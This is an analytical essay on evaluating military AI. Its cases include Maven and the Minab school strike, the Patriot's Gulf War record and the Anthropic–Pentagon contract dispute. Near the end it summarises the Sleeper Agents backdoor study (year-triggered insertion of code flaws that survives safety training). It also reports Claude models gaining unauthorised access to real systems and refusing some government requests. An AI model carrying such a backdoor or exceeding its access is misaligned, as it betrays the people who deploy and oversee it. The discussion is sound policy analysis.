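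*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, documents a change of this kind. The researchers gave the same questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. They traced part of the fall to a change in how readily the model reasoned step by step when asked to. It may not have lost the underlying ability, but users who relied on its answers would have received more wrong ones either way.

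Replacing the model weakens the old evidence still more. According to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, the US government disclosed in a legal brief that the Pentagon was using xAI's model, Grok, in Maven for operations against Iran. Earlier accounts of Maven in that war concern its use with Anthropic's Claude. A test of how well Maven summarises intelligence with Claude would be poor evidence of how well it does so with Grok, even if the screen looked the same to the officer using it.

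The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, calls for retesting a system after it changes, including when machine learning changes it. That is hard to do while meeting the department's goal of adopting new models within 30 days of release. Running 299 trials in 30 days would mean about ten a day for every task on which commanders wanted 99% reliability.

### Whether evaluating a model can assure a weapon

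Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that the usual evaluations of general-purpose models cannot fill this gap. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they contrast these evaluations with assurance, which engineers use to justify relying on a nuclear plant or an aircraft. Engineers start from a defined use in defined conditions, list what could go wrong, set a tolerable rate for each failure, and gather evidence that the system stays below that rate.

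An evaluation of a general model usually lacks most of this. A benchmark measures the share of a set of questions that the model answers correctly, and in red-teaming, testers try to provoke it into harmful output. Neither has a stated operational use or a failure rate that someone agreed in advance to tolerate. Khlaaf and West conclude that AI companies have borrowed the word "safety" for something weaker, and that using their models in the military on this basis lowers standards that other defence systems have to meet.

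The core of the argument is sound, because a model's score on a physics exam is very weak evidence of how often it will omit a warning from an intelligence summary. It is less clear how far the argument counts against general models themselves. Nobody can define conditions for "answering questions from officers", but a developer could define them for a narrow job, such as extracting the date of the most recent photograph from a target file. Testers could then design a trial for that job, with a tolerable error rate. The criticism applies to buyers who use a model without such a trial.

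Those who favour continuous testing reply that the traditional method depends on fixed conditions, which war lacks. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, argued in *Software Is Never Done* (2019) for frequent releases with automated testing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended monitoring AI systems throughout their time in service. On this view, the results of a single test before fielding will become outdated, and delay leaves soldiers fighting with something worse in the meantime. Developers can also run new software in the background, compare its output with analysts' decisions, and let nobody act on that output until the software has performed well.

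Running software in the background answers part of the criticism, since it tests the system in W without putting anyone at risk from it. But once officers act on the output, continuous testing works only if someone finds out which outputs were wrong. Phone companies get that feedback within seconds when a call drops, while an air force may never learn who was in a building. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

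Rare catastrophes are also hard to rule out by monitoring a system in use. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one use in 10,000, a monitor would have to check the results of about 30,000 uses and find no catastrophe. If the true rate is higher, the monitor would learn this only after a catastrophe had happened. Monitoring can therefore extend an assurance case made before fielding, but for the gravest failures it is a poor replacement for one.

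### The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

Combat conditions are W by definition, but battles aren't set up to make performance easy to measure. The best-documented example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile that Raytheon designed to shoot down aircraft and later adapted for use against short-range ballistic missiles. In early 1991, American and Israeli crews fired it at the modified Scud missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. George Lewis, Theodore Postol and John Pike wrote in *Scientific American* in 1999 that the Patriot had succeeded in all 17 of its test intercepts before the war.

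On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. After the war the Army gave success rates of about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel. By April 1992 it had lowered these to about 70% and 40%. Some of the drop came from how success was defined. An Army general explained to Congress that "intercepted", in the president's statement, meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky, not that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

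Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the true figure was far lower. He and Lewis collected television footage of the engagements and examined it frame by frame to see how far from the Scud each Patriot exploded, whether the Scud kept falling afterwards, and whether there was an explosion on the ground. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), they reported that almost every Patriot they could see had missed, many by a wide margin. They concluded that the success rate was very low and might have been zero.

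Robert Stein of Raytheon and the physicist Peter Zimmerman were among those who objected. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second. If the two missiles approached each other at 3 kilometres a second, the distance between them changed by 100 metres between frames. A Patriot has to explode within metres of its target, so a frame could show a wide gap even after a close intercept. Television crews had also filmed only some of the engagements, and often nobody knew exactly where the camera had stood. An object that kept falling might have been an empty missile body, since the Iraqi Scuds tended to break up on the way down.

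The objection about frame rate is strong against measurements of near misses. It is weaker where the gap was several hundred metres, or where a Scud continued on its path and a large explosion followed on the ground. A panel of physicists working under the American Physical Society later reviewed the dispute and largely supported Lewis and Postol's method. The incomplete sample remains a problem for any claim about the overall rate, which is why "very low" is easier to defend than "zero".

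The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, stated its finding in the title of its 1992 report, *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. The Army had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed the warhead in about 25% of engagements. The GAO found the strongest kind of evidence, such as Patriot fragments in recovered Scud debris, for only about 9%. In the other 16%, the data showed at most that a Patriot had exploded close to the Scud. The 9% is the share of engagements with strong proof of success, so the true success rate could be higher, although critics of missile defence have sometimes quoted 9% as that rate.

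Better records would have narrowed the range. Another GAO report from 1992 found that American commanders decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

The same report described a failure of the second premise. The Army had assumed that crews would move their batteries often and run them for only a few hours at a time. By 25 February 1991, the battery guarding Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been on for more than 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in the software's clock had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software arrived the next day. The 17 successful tests could not have exposed the fault, because they followed the Army's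 assumption and the system never ran long enough for the clock error to matter.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The investigators who scored the Patriot badly knew that crews had fired it at Scuds, but for AI weapons even the basic facts of use may be missing. In March 2021 a panel of experts that monitored the United Nations arms embargo on Libya reported on the previous year's fighting between the government in Tripoli and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons involved and called it a lethal autonomous weapons system. It said these systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

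The panel described what the Kargu-2 drone's programming allowed it to do, but gave no evidence that any particular Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode when it attacked. It also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or how often the drone picked the right target. Within weeks of the report becoming widely known, news outlets nevertheless ran headlines saying that a drone had attacked people without human control for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone attacks without an operator's command.

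The panel had little need to answer these questions, because its job was to find breaches of the embargo and the drone's presence in Libya was enough to establish one. Answering them would have required flight logs or the software from a recovered drone, since the wreckage looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The episode is better evidence that autonomous weapons had reached a battlefield by 2020 than that one attacked on its own, though it is still often cited as the first autonomous attack.

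### The school in Minab

The United States used AI in targeting on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Citing Reuters, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven was used in almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death tolls range from 156, including 120 children, in O'Connor's article to the 168 children and 14 adults that Iranian state media reported, according to Egypt Independent. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school, The New York Times (2026) reported.

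Nearly all accounts agree that the target record was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), satellite images taken years before the strike showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances, a playground, and sports markings. American databases still listed the site as military.

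A letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), summarises press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a software tool that was not connected to the database from which the military draws its targets. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

#### Competing explanations

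AI's role in the strike is disputed. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who described the compound as a "deliberate" target, one that people select in advance from a list built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. By this account, the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, so the people who kept the list were responsible for the mistake. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people, also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

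A second explanation appeared in July. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In their letter, the senators cite "expediency" as the reported reason for bypassing the warnings and point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

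Bloomberg's account of the inquiry in September gave AI a larger role. In Chennamkulath's summary of it, officials familiar with the findings listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems alongside the old intelligence and the wrong classification. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

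These explanations are compatible. Analysts could have left a wrong entry in the database, Maven could have passed it on as a recommendation, and officers in a hurry could have dismissed the warning attached to it. Palantir could also be right in a narrow sense, if the software did what its designers intended with the data it had. A trial of Maven's speed or image recognition would not have revealed the problem, because it would not have checked the database, where the fault lay. This supports Khlaaf and West's argument that the whole system must be assured as it is actually used.

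The claim that AI caused the strike means that it would probably not have happened without Maven. Human reviewers had missed the school for years without software speeding up their work, which is evidence against the claim. The ignored warnings are evidence for it, because a slower campaign might have left time to act on them. If most of the first day's 1,000 targets came from a prepared list, they had been reviewed earlier. In that case, the average of 86 seconds per target over 24 hours measures only the pace of the strikes, not how much attention each target received.

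Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people. Software that compares new satellite images with old ones might well have caught the new walls, and Reuters reported that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. The claim is also untested, though the Pentagon could test it by running the software on archived images of every site on the target list and counting the changed sites it finds and the false alarms it raises.

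#### The part played by Claude

Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven conflict, and they have different implications for the Minab strike. The Decoder agrees with Kane and Chaudhry that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti, like *Kill Chain*, describes it as summarising documents. If the first account is right and the 1,000 suggestions covered the day's whole target list, Claude would have suggested the compound in Minab. If the second is right, Claude may have summarised an outdated file on the compound, or handled nothing about it. No public evidence settles what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, and The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know either.

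David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since every published description of Maven includes an officer who approves the strike. But an officer's approval does little to show which explanation is correct, because if the database lists a military compound, the officer will see one on the screen and approve the strike in good conscience.

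#### What the campaign shows about Maven

Maven's error rate cannot be calculated by counting Minab as one disaster among 13,500 strikes, because the Pentagon has not published checks of the other 13,499. Journalists investigated Minab because more than a hundred children died there. A strike that killed one family in an isolated house might have attracted no attention, and would count as a success in any tally of targets hit.

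The number of strikes is good evidence of speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This doesn't mean that Maven chose targets badly, because even good targeting software can't make up for a strategy that overestimates what bombing will achieve. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed.

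#### The state of the inquiry

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to look further into failures going back years. The senators asked for the complete report by 20 July, with an unclassified version for the public. According to Airwars, as of June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. EconoTimes reports that a United Nations mission has since found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

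When O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Almost everything the public knows about AI's role in the strike therefore comes from unnamed current and former officials, some of whom may have reason to blame the software or to clear it.

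## Whose expertise counts

Tests and combat records often don't settle disputes about what a military AI system can do, so people have to decide whom to believe. They may give weight to someone's view because that person knows how engineers built the system, knows how soldiers use it in war, or has the legal authority to decide.

### Building, using and deciding

Predicting how often an image recognition system will cause a wrong strike requires knowing both how the system fails and how people use it. An engineer who trained the network may know that it mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks, while a targeting officer may know that crews at the end of a long shift accept whatever the screen shows them. Neither could work out what the other knows from their own job alone.

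A defence secretary may know neither fact and still have the right to order the system into service. That right comes from elections and law. It determines who is accountable for the result but does not change the system's error rate.

People with one kind of expertise often speak as if they had another. A programmer who says an army doesn't need a weapon is speaking outside his field, and so is a general who vouches for a neural network he has seen only in a briefing.

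### The certainty trough

MacKenzie interviewed many of the people behind American nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy*, and found that the officers and officials who relied on the missiles, but had not produced the accuracy figures, doubted them least. The engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems had more doubts, and talked about errors they had not resolved. People who opposed the missiles or backed a rival weapon, such as the bomber, doubted them most. MacKenzie called this pattern, in which doubt is lowest at a middle distance from the technical work, the certainty trough.

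His explanation is that makers remember the judgements that went into a figure, such as which test flights to leave out, while users receive only the figure. If he is right, a buyer should worry when the only people who vouch for a system are those whose programmes depend on it.

The evidence for the trough is mostly interviews about one technology. MacKenzie drew the curve by impression, without a scale for doubt or distance, and some people do not fit it. As defence secretary, James Schlesinger should have been among the confident users, but he doubted the Pacific test flights. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found another exception among climate modellers in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). Some had grown attached to their models and played down the flaws, and scientists who worked with weather observations were sometimes more sceptical. Makers with a product to sell have an even stronger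 reason to play down flaws.

It can also be hard to say who the maker is. Palantir makes Maven but uses language models that other companies trained, so its engineers may know Maven's interface thoroughly but trust the models without understanding them as well. The trough also describes only who tends to doubt, not who is right, since confident users are sometimes correct and opponents of a weapon sometimes doubt it for no good reason.

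### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against missiles that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to destroy thousands of Soviet warheads in flight using sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. Software would have had to run most of the battle because people could not react in time. One Pentagon study estimated that this software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

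David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had worked for years with the US Navy on aircraft software. He joined an SDI advisory panel on computing in 1985 and resigned that June, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and *American Scientist* published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

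Parnas started from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds fifteen, because small changes in load have small effects. In software, one wrong character can have large effects, so success on two inputs is weak evidence about a third that lies between them. Large programs also have far too many possible states to test them all. In practice, programmers make such programs reliable by releasing them and correcting the failures that appear in real use.

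SDI could not go through that process. No one could stage a full-scale rehearsal with thousands of warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union would have designed its decoys to defeat whatever the programmers had assumed. A real attack would have been over within an hour or so, too soon to fix any errors. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could have good reason to trust it, so the United States would have to keep its nuclear weapons anyway.

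The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible with the right design. It criticised the contractors for planning a tightly connected system and recommended many loosely connected battle stations, which engineers could test separately. Parnas replied that separate tests predict the performance of the whole only if the stations hardly depend on one another. But stations that did not share what they saw would waste shots on the same targets and find it harder to tell warheads from decoys.

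Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the American telephone network, which was also huge and spread out, yet dependable. The network showed that very large software can work well, but it had become dependable through constant use, which SDI would have lacked. Even with that use, an error in a software update spread through AT&T's switches in January 1990 and blocked roughly half of its long-distance calls for nine hours.

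A better reply is that a shield need not be trustworthy to be useful. If Soviet planners could not tell how many warheads would get through, they might hesitate to attack, much as doubts about missile accuracy could make a first strike look too risky. Parnas's argument has little force against a shield meant only to create that uncertainty, but it is very strong against Reagan's, because a country can give up its own nuclear weapons only if it trusts its defence.

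Software experts disagreed. Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's largest software project of the 1960s, saw no reason why engineers could not build the system with existing methods. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, sided more with Parnas, finding a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. The United States never built the full system, so the software was never tested in battle.

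### Why officials listened to physicists first

Some specialists had worried about software long before 1985. The historian Rebecca Slayton explains in *Arguments that Count* (2013) why their worry took so long to matter. During the debate over an earlier missile defence in the late 1960s, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin could show by calculation that cheap decoys would confuse a radar. Computer specialists who opposed the same system relied mainly on their experience that big programs arrive late and full of errors, which officials could treat as opinion.

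The physicists had what Slayton calls a disciplinary repertoire, a shared stock of quantitative rules and methods that makes a judgement look like more than one person's view. By 1985 software engineers had begun to build one, and Parnas could point to published principles about why programs fail. But physicists could still quantify technical shortfalls in a way that software engineers could not. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society reported that laser weapons for missile defence needed to be at least a hundred times more powerful, but nobody could give a comparable figure for how far the software fell short.

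Physicists also had better access. They had advised presidents since the Second World War, and several had Nobel Prizes. Parnas got attention partly because he had resigned from an official panel. These advantages are hard to separate from the repertoire, since advisers gain access partly by producing usable numbers. Whether access or repertoire mattered more, officials heard most about the parts of the system that physicists could calculate and less about software, which may have been the weakest part.

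### Anthropic's argument against autonomous use

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also began with an AI developer's doubts about its own field's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let military customers use it for purposes including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

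On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to take Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive refused in public two days later. The argument of Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, together with his emails to the Pentagon, comes to this:

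1. Frontier models fail too often to select and engage targets without a human.
2. Those failures would cost the lives of soldiers and civilians.
3. The maker knows how its models fail.
4. So the contract should bar this use.

#### Whether the models fail too often

Amodei wrote that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Checking this would require knowing how often Claude picks the wrong target and what error rate a commander could tolerate, and he gave neither number. According to the district court, Anthropic relied on its training and testing of Claude.

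The premise is still plausible. Whoever wants to field a weapon normally has to show that it works, and Judge Rita Lin's district court order records no Pentagon claim that Claude could do the job. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but he also called the company's concerns "understandable". On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents are evidence that the models can do serious things nobody wanted when they act by themselves, though they have little bearing on how well the models recognise a tank.

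The premise also covers only general-purpose models. A small program that steers a drone in its last seconds of flight may be far more dependable at that one task. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Because models improve quickly, the premise could be true of one version of Claude but not of a later one.

#### Whether the failures would cost lives

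A weapon that picks wrong targets will kill the wrong people, so the second premise is nearly certain. But deciding whether to use the weapon requires comparing the deaths from using it with the deaths from doing without it. If an enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, the alternative may be to send soldiers or to let an attack through. Amodei did not make this comparison. If Claude is as unreliable as he believes, the comparison would probably favour a human in most settings, but it might not when a ship is defending itself against a swarm of drones and a person has seconds to react.

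#### What the maker knows

In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This is a careful division of labour, and the first half of it is credible. Anthropic trains Claude and studies its mistakes. It was also arguing against its own financial interest, since it had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and later estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. (A reputation for caution is worth something to the company as well.)

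Anthropic does not see how Claude performs in war. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic may therefore know that Claude makes a certain kind of mistake, but only the Pentagon can find out how often it occurs in an operations centre.

Hegseth pointed out that other vendors had never raised these concerns. Their silence is weak evidence that the models are reliable, because those vendors wanted the contracts. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court.

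#### From a warning to a ban

The conclusion does not follow from the first three premises. A maker who knows that a product is unfit for some purpose has good reason to warn the buyer, but to justify a ban in the contract, Anthropic also has to show either that the buyer might ignore the warning or that a seller is entitled to refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong.

Amodei relied mainly on the second when he wrote that the company would not knowingly provide a product that put people at risk. Sellers ordinarily have the right to refuse such a sale, whatever their expertise. He could have supported the first by citing the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. The premises would have more directly supported a clause lifting the ban once Claude had passed an operational test with an agreed error rate. The statement contains no such clause, but Amodei did offer joint research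 to make the models more reliable, which he wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic's other restriction, on mass surveillance of Americans, has a different basis. Amodei argued that such surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values" and that the law had fallen behind the technology. Knowing how Claude fails gives Anthropic no special authority on democratic values, but it does help the company judge how easily a model could combine scattered purchase and phone records into a picture of someone's life.

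### The Pentagon's reply

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He wrote that the Pentagon must have access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

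Hegseth's claim is about authority. It would hold even if Claude chose the wrong target half the time, because his point was that the government, not a supplier, should decide what to do about such errors. Amodei had already accepted much of this, writing that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another contractor. The remaining dispute was whether a restriction agreed at the time of sale is itself a military decision.

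The Pentagon's best evidence is Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Having to call a supplier during an attack would be a real problem for an officer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, objects more generally to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

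However, to judge whether an autonomous weapon running on Claude would be "lawful", the Pentagon's lawyers would still need to know how well Claude tells targets from civilians, which is the technical question Anthropic's warning was about.

### Whether Anthropic could disable a deployed model

To justify the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, which shifted the focus from Claude's capabilities to Anthropic's control over the model. He wrote that the company could disable the model or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data and might contain hidden biases or back doors.

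Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. By their account, the company hands over a finished model that runs on systems Anthropic cannot access, so it cannot see, change or shut down the model there. The model does not learn from use, so its behavior cannot drift. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and approves before installation. The restrictions on military use were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

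The government offered no evidence against this, and its position changed. In a statement on 17 March, Michael still said that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions of Claude. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued that Anthropic might poison a future model.

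A supplier poisoning its own model is a more serious worry than a remote off-switch. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have approved the model. The Pentagon's tests might therefore miss a trap set by a supplier, although the Pentagon gave the court no evidence that its tests had such a gap.

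But any supplier could do this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. It said the difference was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. That is a judgement about people, and officials had some basis for it. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else, and that Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

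Between February and March, the Pentagon went from wanting unrestricted use of Claude to calling it a black box in hostile hands. This change is consistent with MacKenzie's trough, in which a committed user who falls out with the maker moves from the group with the least doubt to the group with the most. The change may also have been tactical. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

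### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in two different courts. It challenged his use of Section 3252 in the district court in California, where Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Challenges to actions under Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

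| Issue | District court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
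| Notice to the company | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered any | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The laws' different wording explains part of the split. It is hard to describe an honest company that insists on its terms as an adversary intent on subversion, and Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, and that disagreement had little to do with the wording.

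#### What each court did with the technical claims

Lin treated the off-switch as a question of fact and found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works. She called Anthropic's account undisputed, meaning that the government brought no evidence against it, which is weaker support than an independent inspection of the Pentagon's systems would have been. She found no emergency in future versions because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. She also gave weight to government conduct that did not fit the alleged fear, such as the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and the later talks with the company about its newer model, Mythos.

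Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court majority argued that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument did not depend on Anthropic having an off-switch. It has some merit, because a department that keeps an old model for safety will fall behind.

The majority also relied on Claude's refusals. Katsas wrote that the company's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. A refusal is a failure for the user whatever its cause, but this case is poor evidence of how often the government version would refuse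 a military request.

At the hearing in May, the judges had put the worry more broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks fairly describe frontier models, including those of the suppliers who replaced Anthropic. They also resemble the premise of Anthropic's own argument that an unpredictable model should not choose whom to kill. The judges took the same unpredictability as a reason the Pentagon might not want Anthropic's model at all. Since unpredictability does not distinguish Claude from its rivals, the majority must have relied mainly on the company's refusal to sign.

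#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about what the law means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, sets out the two readings. The majority used a dictionary sense of "manipulate", roughly to control something skilfully, so the question became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Henderson read the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly and put them in a contract.

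Her warning about the consequences is persuasive. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that insists on any limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable is a security risk by definition, and Anthropic's replacement will know this when it negotiates. If makers who report a weakness and refuse to sell for that use risk losing all their defence business, fewer will report weaknesses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for preferring a dictionary to Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. The majority reasons that Congress wrote "any person" and could have written "adversary", as it had in the older law.

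#### Later steps

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A few days later the legal analyst Samuel Morse judged a rehearing likely, mainly because the full court had undone three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

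### When deference follows expertise

Judges defer to officials on national security partly because officials usually know more and partly because the law gives them the choice, and these two reasons support deference on different questions. Katsas invoked the second when he wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

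Officers know how much harm a refused request would do in the middle of a raid and judges do not, so a judge who defers to them on that point is deferring to expertise. Whether to accept that risk in return for a better model is a value judgment, and the Pentagon's authority is reason enough to defer to it. Whether Anthropic can reach into a classified network and switch Claude off is an engineering question. Hegseth's office gives him no insight into it, so a judge who accepts his answer without evidence is deferring only to his authority.

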